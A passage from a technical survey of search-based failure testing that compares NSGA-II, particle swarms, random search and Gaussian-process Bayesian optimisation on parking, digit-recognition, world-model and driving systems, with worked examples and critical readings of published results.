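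| Test | Smallest gap (m) | Car's speed at that moment (m/s) | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |

B dominates D because it has a smaller gap and a higher speed. No test dominates A, which has the smallest gap, or C, which has the highest speed. Nothing dominates B either, since A is slower and C has a wider gap. So A, B and C form the first front. NSGA-II then removes these three and repeats the comparison among the remaining tests to find the second front, which here is D. The first front of all possible inputs is the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

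After each generation, NSGA-II pools the parents and children and fills the next population one front at a time. When a front is too big for the remaining places, it keeps the tests with the largest crowding distances. To calculate these, it sorts the front by one score and, for each test, divides the difference between its two neighbours' scores by the range of the whole front. It repeats this for the other score and adds the results. It gives the tests at the ends an infinite distance so that it keeps them.

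With only three tests on the front, B's distance is always 2. If we add a test E with a gap of 1.5 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, it also belongs to the first front. E's neighbours are A and B, so its distance is (2 − 1)/3 + (5 − 2)/4 = 1.08. B's neighbours are now E and C, so its distance is (4 − 1.5)/3 + (6 − 3)/4 = 1.58. If NSGA-II can keep only three tests, it keeps A and C because they are the ends of the front, and B because it is less crowded than E.

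Both steps compare only scores, not the inputs that produced them. In the invented pedestrian example, the larger failure region contains fast collisions and the smaller one slow collisions. Both kinds have a gap of zero, so a fast collision dominates a slow one. Once NSGA-II has enough fast collisions to fill its population, it drops the slow ones and stops producing children from them. The log may still contain a slow collision, but the search will no longer look for others like it.

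(Testers have also used NSGA-II on chat applications, covered in "Searching for failures of language models", and "Twenty optimisers compared at four budgets" discusses what it costs in configuration tuning.)

### Particle swarms

A particle swarm has no parents or children. Each particle is an input with a velocity, which determines how its values change before the next test:

new velocity = w × velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (group's best − position)

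new position = position + new velocity

The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, and the weight w is its inertia. The second pulls it towards the best input it has tested, and the third towards the best input any particle has tested. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose a particle is testing a car speed of 40 and its velocity is 5. Its own best speed is 44 and the group's best is 60. With w = 0.5, both constants at 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the three terms are 2.5, 2.4 and 18. The particle moves by 22.9 to a speed of 62.9, slightly past the group's best. Swarms explore by overshooting like this. High inertia makes particles overshoot further and possibly skip a failure region, while low inertia keeps them near the best results so far. In trial runs, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati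 got better coverage by reducing the inertia during the search than by keeping it fixed.

Particles can also overshoot the allowed range. When the experimenters stopped them at the limit, the particles got stuck there and coverage was worse, so the experimenters made them bounce back instead. The best setting probably depends on the system. Particles that stick to the limits might do very well on the gearbox requirement AT1 from the previous section, where the failures lie at full throttle.

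All the particles in an ordinary swarm move towards the same group best, which is unhelpful for finding several regions. OMOPSO, a version that optimises several scores at once, keeps an archive of tests that no other test dominates. Each particle moves towards a member of this archive, preferably one in an uncrowded part of the front. OMOPSO also mutates some particles.

### Why a front may cover failures poorly

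Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue that any search for the Pareto front, whether by NSGA-II, OMOPSO or another method, is badly suited to covering failures. In a small invented example, a system has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The two scores are the distances from (x, y) to the points (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5), and a test fails if both are below 0.3.

If an input is off the line segment between those two points, moving it slightly towards the segment lowers both scores. On the segment, lowering one score raises the other, so the segment contains all the best trade-offs. The segment is only 0.2 long, while the failures fill a lens-shaped region that extends 0.28 above and below it and covers 16.5% of the input space. A search that ends up with all its tests on the segment leaves most of the lens untested.

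The general argument assumes mainly that the search uses Pareto dominance on several scores and that the failing combinations of scores form a region with as many dimensions as there are scores. Most oracles built from thresholds meet the second assumption. For example, "gap below one metre and speed above two metres per second" marks out an area in the plane of gap and speed. With m scores, the Pareto front has at most m − 1 dimensions, so it is too thin to fill the failing region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue that the same is true of the input space if no input or score is redundant. With n inputs, the set of optimal inputs then has at most n − 1 dimensions, while the set of failures has n. With two scores and three inputs, as in the parking system, the optimal inputs usually form only a curve inside a solid region of failures.

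The argument can fail if the scores are flat. For example, if every collision gets the same gap and the same severity, all the collisions tie and the best inputs can fill the whole failure region. The argument also depends on the region's shape. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) distinguishes failures that form blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. A curve covers a block badly, but it could cover a strip well if the strip runs along the front.

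The most important gap in the argument is that it describes only where a search ends up, whereas a tester can keep every failure found on the way. In the lens example, a first generation of 40 random tests would include six or seven failures spread across the lens, and these stay in the log whatever the search does next. No finite set of tests can fill an area anyway, even if the tests are random. The practical question is how many tests a method runs across the whole region before it narrows down, and only an experiment can answer it. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati counted every failure from every generation, so their experiment is a fairer test of these methods than their theory.

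### The parking and digit experiments

The parking system steers a car to a free space and detects obstacles with a laser sensor. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an object and crosses the car's path. The search varied three inputs: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds). One score was an adjusted distance that favours runs with the pedestrian in front of the car, and the other was the car's speed when it was closest to the pedestrian. Three oracles set increasingly strict thresholds on these scores, which made the failure regions smaller.

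The second system was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The experimenters took 20 images of a 5 that the network classified correctly, stored the strokes as curves and let the search move the points that define the curves. The first score was the network's confidence in "5" minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and a test failed if this difference was below −0.5, −0.7 or −0.95, depending on the oracle. The second score was the average brightness of the strokes, which the search tried to reduce. None of the oracles used brightness, so part of the Pareto front may consist of dim digits that the network reads correctly.

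To measure coverage, the experimenters first located the failures by running the parking system on a grid of 25 values per input, or 15,625 tests. The paper gives the running time as 43 hours in one place and 86.8 in another, so each test took roughly 10 or 20 seconds. They then calculated the Coverage Inverted Distance, which is the average distance from a failing grid point to the nearest failure that the search had found. A lower value means better coverage.

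Suppose there is one input and the failing grid points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If a search finds the failures at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distances from the four points to the nearest failure found are 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.15. If a second search finds only the failures at 0.2 and 0.9, the distances are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05. The second search gets the better value with fewer failures because it reached both failing regions.

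The measure gives every failing grid point the same weight, so a region with 1% of the failing points has little effect on the average, even if it reveals a separate fault. Regions that fit between grid points don't count at all. The measure is also useless for everyday testing, because it takes thousands of tests to find what a search with far fewer might have missed. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati recommend it only for comparing algorithms.

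They ran each method ten times. The table gives the average distances for the parking system after 2,000 tests. The next part explains the variant in the column for NSGA-II with added diversity.

| Oracle | Share of grid that fails | Random search | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with added diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
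| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the lowest average with every parking oracle. With the loosest one, each of its ten runs covered the failures better than any run of NSGA-II or OMOPSO. It also beat both methods with all three digit oracles. Its lead was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve comparisons, the exception being against NSGA-II with the strictest parking oracle. The experimenters repeated the calculation with smaller grids and with a different way of spreading the reference points, and random search still came first.

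Tuning doesn't explain the result. The experimenters used trial runs to choose settings for NSGA-II's diverse variant and OMOPSO, including some settings chosen specifically for coverage, while random search has no settings to tune.

In single runs with the loosest parking oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures, random search found 89 and OMOPSO found 57. NSGA-II's failures lay close together, while those from random search were scattered through the whole failure region. This clustering offset the advantage of NSGA-II's larger number, since an extra failure can never increase the Coverage Inverted Distance. With the strictest oracle, NSGA-II found 111 failures, random search found 10 and OMOPSO found 5. OMOPSO also had worse coverage than random search in these runs.

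The digit results are less informative about hard testing problems because between 18% and 27% of the digits on the reference grid failed. At that rate, 1,000 random tests should find around 200 failures, which leaves little for a guided search to improve. The high failure rate also suggests that some of the altered images may no longer look like a 5. The experimenters limited the size of the changes, but their safeguards did not include having a person look at the images.

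The ranking also depends on the number of tests. On the parking system, random search was ahead of ordinary NSGA-II from about 300 tests onwards, but it overtook the more diverse version only after about 500 tests with the middle oracle and 1,500 with the strictest. The study therefore doesn't show that random search would cover rare failures best with only 200 tests. The early averages are unreliable, though, because with the strictest oracle 37% of random searches would find no failure in 250 tests, which leaves the distance to the nearest failure undefined.

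Sorokin, Safin and Nejati describe two earlier studies that disagreed about diversity. Ebadi and colleagues (2021) found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random search, while Humeniuk and colleagues (2023) found random search more diverse than NSGA-II. Ebadi and colleagues measured the average distance between failures, which can be misleading. If failures can occur anywhere between 0 and 1, twenty evenly spaced failures cover the whole range with an average distance of 0.37, while ten failures at each end miss everything in between but have a higher average distance of 0.53.

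### Finding the first failure

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati conclude that Pareto search is still the better choice for finding a single failure quickly. On the parking system, NSGA-II found its first failure after an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations with the loosest, middle and strictest oracles, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random search.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. If an iteration is a generation of 40 tests, the grid can be used to calculate how long random search should take to find a failure. Under the loosest oracle, 3.6% of inputs fail, so 40 random tests include at least one failure 77% of the time. Random search should therefore need 1.3 iterations on average, but the reported average is 5. The same calculation gives 4.8 iterations for the middle oracle and 6.8 for the strictest. Bad luck over ten runs could plausibly raise those two averages to the reported 7 and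 10, but it is very unlikely to raise 1.3 to 5. Perhaps the experimenters counted iterations differently for random search.

NSGA-II has no advantage over the calculated values with the loosest oracle and almost none with the middle one. This makes sense, because its first generation is a nearly random sample and often contains a failure before any selection has taken place. With the strictest oracle, it needed roughly 136 tests, against a calculated 272. That fits the pattern for simulated annealing, where guidance started to help at around 200 tests.

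### Adding novelty

One remedy is to reward the search for trying inputs far from those already tried. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, uses only this reward and ignores how close a test came to failure. This keeps the search from getting stuck near one local optimum, but it also gives up the information that makes guided search efficient, so testers usually combine novelty with other scores.

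In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool to map the boundary of the failure regions. It searches for pairs of similar inputs on which a system behaves differently, and keeps the pairs far from one another. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati had a different goal, so they added two components of DeepJanus to NSGA-II.

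The first component is an extra score, the distance from an input to an archive of earlier tests. A test enters the archive only if it is more than a set distance (0.29 for the parking system) from every test already there. The experimenters added tests one at a time, so two nearly identical inputs from the same generation could not both enter. The other component, repopulation, replaces the most dominated members of each generation with new random inputs.

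These changes closed 60.6% of NSGA-II's gap to random search on the parking system and 43.7% on the digits, an average of 52.1%. Random search still covered the failures significantly better with four of the six oracles. With the other two, the middle and strictest parking oracles, the remaining differences could be due to chance.

Novelty scoring may have failed to close the gap because a test can reach the first front just by being far from all the others, even if the system passes it comfortably. The search then uses part of its budget on safe inputs, and in the plotted run with the loosest oracle it found 137 failures, down from 429. Repopulation may have failed because it is random search on a fraction of the budget. To close the gap, the remaining tests would have to reach new parts of the failure region more often than random tests do, but selection by score sends them back towards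 the worst collisions.

Dong and colleagues also warn that a good range of trade-offs between scores doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. They describe quality-diversity methods, which sort tests into categories of behaviour and keep the best in each. These methods could keep a slow collision in its own category even though a fast one dominates it. The parking study left them out because they don't use Pareto dominance, so its negative result doesn't apply to them.

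### When the front is the goal

Sometimes the tester wants the Pareto front itself. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, looked for combinations of image or text corruptions that reduce a model's performance a lot while changing its inputs little. They have no interest in a combination if another one causes a larger drop and leaves the images more recognisable. In the parking system, by contrast, a slow collision can reveal a fault that a faster one doesn't. Arif and colleagues measured how soon a search finds the best trade-offs, while Sorokin, Safin and Nejati measured how well it covers all failures. NSGA-II can therefore do well in one study and badly in the other.

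Each test in TESTNAV applies one combination of four corruptions to a whole set of inputs. For images, the corruptions are noise, blur, brightness and pixelation, each at one of six levels from none to severe. That gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, few enough that Arif and colleagues ran them all to find the true Pareto front. They did the same for a model that detects paraphrased questions and for a small code-writing model from 2022, tested on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used two measures of resemblance for each kind of input.

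They compared NSGA-II with three other methods. A greedy search moved to the best neighbouring combination and restarted when it got stuck. An ordinary genetic algorithm used one combined score, the smaller of performance loss and resemblance. Random search tried the combinations in random order. For each method, they plotted the share of the front found so far against the number of combinations tried, and calculated the curve's average height. A method that finds the front early scores close to 1, and random search scores about 0.5.

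| Inputs and measure of resemblance | Combinations on the front | NSGA-II | Genetic algorithm, one score | Greedy search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 27 | 0.704 | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | 27 | 0.686 | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.782 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.502 |
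| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.631 | 0.751 | 0.490 |

NSGA-II beat random search in all eight cases and came first in three, including both image cases. Arif and colleagues argue that Pareto search helps when the front is broad, because the crowding distance keeps the search spread along it. A search with one combined score concentrates on a single kind of trade-off, which is enough when the front is small. The table mostly supports this, since NSGA-II won on three of the four largest fronts and on none of the smaller ones. But greedy search clearly won on the largest front, which has 30 combinations, so size can't be the whole explanation.

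NSGA-II still needed 464 to 1,157 tests, or 36% to 89% of all combinations, to find the complete front. Testing combinations in random order would take about 1,250 tests on average to find all 27 members of an image front. The saving can be worthwhile when each test means running a model on 10,000 images, but NSGA-II doesn't suit a budget of 60 tests, because its first generation alone used 110.

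The comparison also slightly favours NSGA-II. Arif and colleagues tested 64 candidate configurations in 5,120 trial runs on the same benchmarks and chose the one with which NSGA-II found the front most reliably. They used the same settings for the ordinary genetic algorithm, although others might have suited it better.

Arif and colleagues also ran the evolutionary search with only one of the two scores at a time, and the results make it unclear how much searching these benchmarks require. With performance loss alone, the search scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order, because it favored combinations that ruin the inputs. With resemblance alone, it scored between 0.612 and 0.771. The top of that range is above NSGA-II's best result of 0.730, so in at least one case optimizing resemblance alone found the front sooner. Mild corruptions apparently make up much of the front. Resemblance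 can also be calculated without running the model under test, so a tester could sort all 1,296 combinations by resemblance in advance and test them in that order. Arif and colleagues didn't include this simple baseline, which might be hard to beat.

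## Gaussian-process search with fewer than 200 tests

Gaussian-process search, a form of Bayesian optimisation, refits its surrogate model to all past scores after each test, whereas a genetic algorithm discards most scores after using them to choose which inputs to combine next. The extra calculation is worthwhile when tests are slow and the limit is between a few dozen and 200 tests.

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to world models, which are neural networks that predict what will happen if an agent takes certain actions. A robot's planner can use a world model as a simulator. A model with a low average error can still predict very badly from some starting positions, and the planner then bases its actions on a wrong forecast.

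The main experiment tested LeWorldModel on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each input consists of the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Each of these six numbers can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Shi and colleagues removed those in which the block started within 80 pixels of the agent or the goal, leaving 12,016. For each test, they ran the task from the same start with eight random seeds, compared the world model's predictions with what happened, and averaged the four largest errors. They subtracted a penalty if the run had much less activity than a normal one, for example if the agent hardly moved the block. A high score means the model did badly, so a search succeeded if it found a score of at least 1.60.

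### How a Gaussian process predicts untested scores

Before the first test, the tester chooses a prior, which consists of an expected score, an uncertainty around it, and a kernel. The kernel is a formula for how closely the scores of two inputs are related. The name "Gaussian" comes from the assumption that the scores of any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A common kernel makes the correlation between two scores

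exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades. Shi and colleagues scaled each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and started with ℓ = 0.25, which is one step of their grid. Inputs one step apart in a single coordinate then have a correlation of 0.61, and inputs two steps apart have 0.14. The program adjusts the length scales as scores come in.

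In the invented pedestrian example, the score is the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. If the prior is a gap of 5 metres with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 2 metres, and the first test gives a gap of 1 metre, then an input whose correlation with the tested one is r has a predicted gap of 5 + r(1 − 5) metres and an uncertainty of 2√(1 − r²) metres.

| Distance from the test | Correlation | Predicted gap (m) | Uncertainty (m) |
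|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | under 0.001 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With several tests, the prediction has to combine them. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the standard equations for a prior mean of zero. With a prior mean of m they become

μ(x) = m + k(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

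σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(K + s²I)⁻¹kᵀ.

In these equations, μ(x) is the predicted score of input x and σ(x) is its uncertainty. The list y holds the scores so far, k holds the covariance between x and each past test, and K holds the covariances between past tests. The noise variance s² accounts for systems whose scores change when the same test is repeated, and I is the identity matrix. Because of the inverse matrix, two nearly identical tests carry little more weight than one. Because y appears only in the first equation, the uncertainty for a fixed kernel depends on where the tests were, not on their results.

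### Choosing the next test

An acquisition function combines the prediction μ and its uncertainty σ into a single number, which the search uses to choose the next input to test. When low scores are bad, the simplest choice is the lower confidence bound, μ − βσ, where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets, and the search tests the input with the lowest bound. When high scores are bad, as with the world model, the search tests the input with the highest upper bound, μ + βσ, a method called GP-UCB.

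Suppose the search must choose between candidate A, with a predicted score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and candidate B, with a predicted score of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With β = 2, the lower bounds are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 for B. The search picks B, although its predicted score is higher, because its actual score could plausibly be much lower.

Other rules compare candidates with the best score so far, b. Probability of improvement is the chance of beating b, which is Φ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Expected improvement also counts by how much:

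(b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. With b = 0.9, the rules disagree.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |
| Probability of beating 0.9 | 84% | 27% | A |
| Expected improvement on 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.084 | A |
| Probability of a score below 0 | practically 0% | 0.8% | B |

If a test fails when its score is below zero, only B has a realistic chance of failing. The two rules that pick A are good at making small improvements, but a tester looking for a first failure needs a score below zero. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues therefore tried a version of probability of improvement that aims for a fixed target of 0 or −1 in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (2025).

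The confidence bound also picks A if β is below 1, and testers use widely different values. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) set β to 3, while Shi and colleagues used 0.35 in their own method. Ramezani and colleagues used √(0.125 log(2j + 1)), where j is the number of simulations so far. This grows from 0.37 at the first simulation to 0.97 at the thousandth, so the bound would not pick B in the first thousand simulations.

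Thompson sampling does not use β. It draws one complete score function at random from the surrogate's posterior distribution and tests the input where that function is lowest. Entropy search picks the test expected to most reduce uncertainty about which input has the lowest score. Shahrooei and colleagues use several simulators and divide this expected reduction by the computation needed to run each one, so their search chooses both an input and a simulator to run it on.

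These rules all need some data, so the first tests are random. Shi and colleagues started with three random tests, Wang and colleagues with 20 out of 75, and Ramezani and colleagues with two for every input parameter.

### What 64 queries achieved

Shi and colleagues ran random search, GP-UCB and their own method, BasinLens, 64 times each on the 12,016 starting positions. The table gives the share of runs that reached a score of 1.60.

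| Queries | Random search | GP-UCB | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

The figure for random search suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs reach the threshold. At that rate, random search would need roughly 290 queries to match GP-UCB's 40.6% and 440 to match BasinLens, so both methods appear to need about a quarter as many queries as random search, or fewer. These estimates are rough because they rest on seven successful random runs.

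BasinLens and GP-UCB are very unlikely to have beaten random search by luck. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.000004 for BasinLens. It reports none for GP-UCB, but GP-UCB succeeded in 26 of 64 runs, against seven for random search, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments.

The evidence that BasinLens beats GP-UCB is weaker. Of the 27 paired runs in which only one method reached the 1.60 threshold, BasinLens succeeded in 18 and GP-UCB in nine (one-sided p = 0.061). The differences at thresholds of 1.55 and 1.62 were even less convincing. BasinLens did have a statistically significant lead in average best score per run (1.572 against 1.547, p = 0.0027) and in success rate averaged over 16 thresholds (57% against 47%, p = 0.004). Neither measure showed a significant difference on this grid at 16 or 32 queries. On smaller grids of 576 and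 3,510 inputs, BasinLens's average best score at 32 queries was significantly higher, by 0.040 and 0.027 respectively.

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck, so Shi and colleagues re-ran some of the selected inputs with new random seeds. On the 576-input grid, BasinLens's selections averaged 1.311 in the retest, compared with 1.292 for random search's, 1.278 for GP-UCB's and 1.186 for the task's default start. The comparison is loose because the methods had selected different numbers of inputs and not all of them had complete retests. Still, on a grid this small, guided search seems to have had little advantage over random search after retesting.

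The retests also showed that bad predictions cluster. On the 3,510-input grid, the experimenters tested the eight worst inputs BasinLens had found and every input one grid step away from them. The average score was 1.252, compared with 0.546 around randomly chosen inputs. A Gaussian process depends on this kind of smoothness, because if each failure were an isolated point, a high score would give no reason to test nearby.

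It is less clear that these failures matter for control. A planner made better progress when it ranked its options with the true simulator than with the world model, but the gap was 0.443 for high-error starts and 0.471 for starts with middling errors. High prediction error was therefore a poor guide to how much progress the planner lost by using the world model.

### What BasinLens adds

After each query, BasinLens takes the four highest-scoring inputs so far and lists every valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate. For example, a variant might move the agent to another column and leave the block and the goal in place. Each of the four has at most 24 such variants. BasinLens then adds the 16 inputs with the best upper bounds anywhere on the grid. It ranks the combined list mostly by upper bound, with small bonuses for having a high-scoring parent, being close to the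 best inputs, and being far from everything already tested.

The single-coordinate changes help when the coordinates mean different things, because they give the search useful steps before the surrogate has been fitted to many scores. The kernel treats moving the agent and moving the goal by the same fraction of their ranges as equivalent unless the scores show a difference, and a few dozen scores may be too few to show one.

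On other input spaces, BasinLens had no advantage. When the experimenters varied only one factor, GP-UCB found an input from the worst 2% in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens in 86.7%. On a grid of 431 combinations, GP-UCB and BasinLens each found an input from the worst 5% in about 80% of runs with 32 queries, and random search did so in 83%. With eight queries, GP-UCB succeeded in 48% of runs and random search in 36%. Two variants of BasinLens reached 96% on this grid. Both replaced the Gaussian process with a quadratic formula that includes products of pairs of coordinates, which probably suits a task where the agent's position matters mainly relative to the block's. In four experiments on world models of Atari games, where the inputs include lists of joystick actions, either random search or a plain confidence-bound search did best.

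### Comparisons with genetic algorithms on driving systems

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared Gaussian-process search with a genetic algorithm (explained in "Genetic algorithms, NSGA-II and particle swarms on automated parking and digit recognition"). In each of 409 recorded traffic scenes, they altered the path of one nearby vehicle to try to make a driving program called P3 plan a route into a collision. The program received simulated laser-sensor data that matched the altered scene. In the original scenes, 8.5% of P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds.

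| Method | Tests per scene | GPU time per scene | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 75 | 4 minutes | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 80 minutes | 23.3% |
| Gradient estimation (NES) | 400 | 20 minutes | 19.1% |
| Gradient estimation (Bandit-TD) | 100 | 5 minutes | 14.6% |
| Stepwise local search | 100 | 5 minutes | 14.7% |

Over all 409 scenes, the Gaussian process used about 25 GPU-hours and the genetic algorithm about 540. Because the genetic algorithm keeps its best candidate, its best score after 75 tests can't have been better than after 1,600, so a comparison at equal budgets would have favoured the Gaussian process even more. Wang and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's success to the small number of input parameters and to a score too jagged for gradient estimates.

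The experiment doesn't show how much of this 75 random tests would have achieved, because the method the paper calls random search is a local search that changes one input at a time and continues from the improved version. Elsewhere, the paper reports a collision rate of 32.0% for what appears to be the same Gaussian-process search, and it has no significance tests. The result is also historical, since P3 dates from 2020, and the test judged a single five-second plan that the program could not revise.

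Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, included true random search in their comparison. They tested a neural network that steers a simulated car along a winding track, searching for positions of three obstacles that would make the car crash. They repeated each method's search 20 times, stopping each time at the first failure. The table also gives the number of control loops, the cycles in which the network reads its sensor and issues a command, because a run that ends early uses less simulation.

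| Method | Environments tested | Control loops |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Gaussian process | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search without a score | 135 | 7,192 |
| Best tree search | 89 | 4,524 |

The tree searches are Elimelech and colleagues' own method. Each new environment is an altered copy of an earlier one, and the simulator recalculates only the part of the drive that the alteration affects. The best version usually alters the environment in which the car came closest to crashing. Otherwise, it alters one that leads towards an unexplored part of the space.

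The Gaussian process's lead of 59 environments over random search, a saving of about a third, could easily be chance. The number of random environments needed to find a first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 41 environments. The tree search without a score had a similar lead of 47 over random search, which is probably luck. It replaces some obstacles in an earlier environment with new ones at random positions, which shouldn't make a crash more likely than in a fresh random environment. Its saving per environment, 53 control loops against 64, is more believable because it comes from simulating less.

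The settings may also have affected the results. The genetic algorithm had a population of only four, and the Gaussian process used the default options of a Python package. Neither study shows which method would do better if both were well tuned and given the same number of tests.

### Many input parameters

Adding parameters spreads the tests out. If inputs are random and each parameter runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two inputs grows by one-sixth with each parameter. With a length scale of 0.25, the scores of two inputs at that distance have a correlation of 0.07 with two parameters, 0.0003 with six, and practically zero with 40. A longer length scale raises the correlation, but it gives good predictions only if the score changes that slowly.

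Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit of GP-UCB at roughly ten parameters. With more parameters, the surrogate is most uncertain at the edges of the input space, where there are tests on only one side, so the acquisition function keeps choosing tests at the extremes of the ranges. They compared GP-UCB with TuRBO, which fits its surrogate only inside a trust region, a box around the best test so far. The box doubles in size when the search keeps improving and halves when the search stalls. Once the box becomes too small, the search restarts with a new one.

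The table shows six of their results on the control systems described in "Simulated annealing on a benchmark of control systems". Each entry gives the share of 20 runs that found a failure within 1,000 simulations, followed by the average number of simulations in the successful runs. The last column gives the results of a simple method that alternates between corners of the input space and random points.

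| Requirement | Parameters | Plain search | TuRBO with confidence bound | Corners and random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, no. 2 | 40 | 100% (13) | 100% (87) | 100% (3) |
| Gearbox, no. 9 | 40 | 0% | 100% (225) | 0% |
| Line of cars, no. 2 | 40 | 100% (6) | 90% (104) | 100% (1) |
| Line of cars, no. 4 | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% |
| Levitating magnet | 12 | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 100% (83) |
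| F-16 | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 5% (767) |

Plain search works well when extreme inputs cause the failures, but the corner method also works well then, usually needs fewer simulations, and doesn't need a surrogate. When failures lie away from the edges, plain search can fail completely. On 11 requirements that Ramezani and colleagues class as hard, plain search succeeded in an average of 16% of runs, compared with 80% for TuRBO.

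That comparison is somewhat unfair to plain search, because "hard" here means hard for the corner method, which favors extremes just as plain search does. On the 13 easier requirements with full results, plain search succeeded in 97% of runs and TuRBO in 79%. Over all 24 requirements, the averages are 60% for plain search and 79% for TuRBO, so TuRBO is still ahead, but by much less than on the hard ones.

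TuRBO needed more than 200 simulations on average for eight of the 11 hard requirements. The true totals may be higher, because the published averages seem to leave out the initial random sample. With 40 parameters, that sample should take 80 simulations, yet plain search averaged six on one such requirement.

The time to fit the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of tests, because fitting inverts a matrix with one row and one column per test. Going from 100 tests to 200 multiplies the work by eight, and going from 64 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 3,800. A laptop inverts a 200-by-200 matrix in milliseconds, so fitting time hardly matters with fewer than 200 tests, but it becomes an obstacle with many thousands.

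Parashar and colleagues blame this kind of scaling for the poor result of BAMS, a method with a Gaussian-process surrogate, on nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving scenes. BAMS did worse than their own method over 170 tests. The number of dimensions seems a more likely cause than the number of tests. They described each scene by 384 numbers, and 170 tests are very few for learning how a score varies over so many dimensions.

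### Discrete inputs and flat scores

The usual kernels assume that inputs are numbers in continuous ranges. Elimelech and colleagues had to adapt their problem in several ways before they could run the Gaussian process. They fixed the number of obstacles at three. Because the winding track doesn't fill a rectangular box, they also replaced ordinary coordinates with the distance along the track and the closeness to its right-hand edge.

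The encoding used for the Gaussian process probably still wasted information. Three obstacles can be listed in six orders that all describe the same environment, but an ordinary kernel measures distances between the lists. A test of one order then has little effect on the predictions for the other five. The genetic algorithm and the tree search can swap or move obstacles without this encoding.

Shi and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by using the surrogate to select only from a finite list of valid inputs. This works for 12,016 candidates but not for a space too large to list, such as all possible prompts. "Searching for failures of language models" covers Bayesian search over prompts, and "Twenty optimisers compared at four budgets" covers surrogates that suit categories better, such as random forests and tree-structured Parzen models.

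Flat scores also cause trouble, because they give the surrogate nothing to learn from. One of Ramezani and colleagues' requirements concerns an exact sequence of gears, so nearly every input gets the same score. Plain search never falsified this requirement. TuRBO falsified it in 25% to 45% of runs, depending on the acquisition rule, and the method of corners and random points did so in 30%.

### Concentration on one failure region

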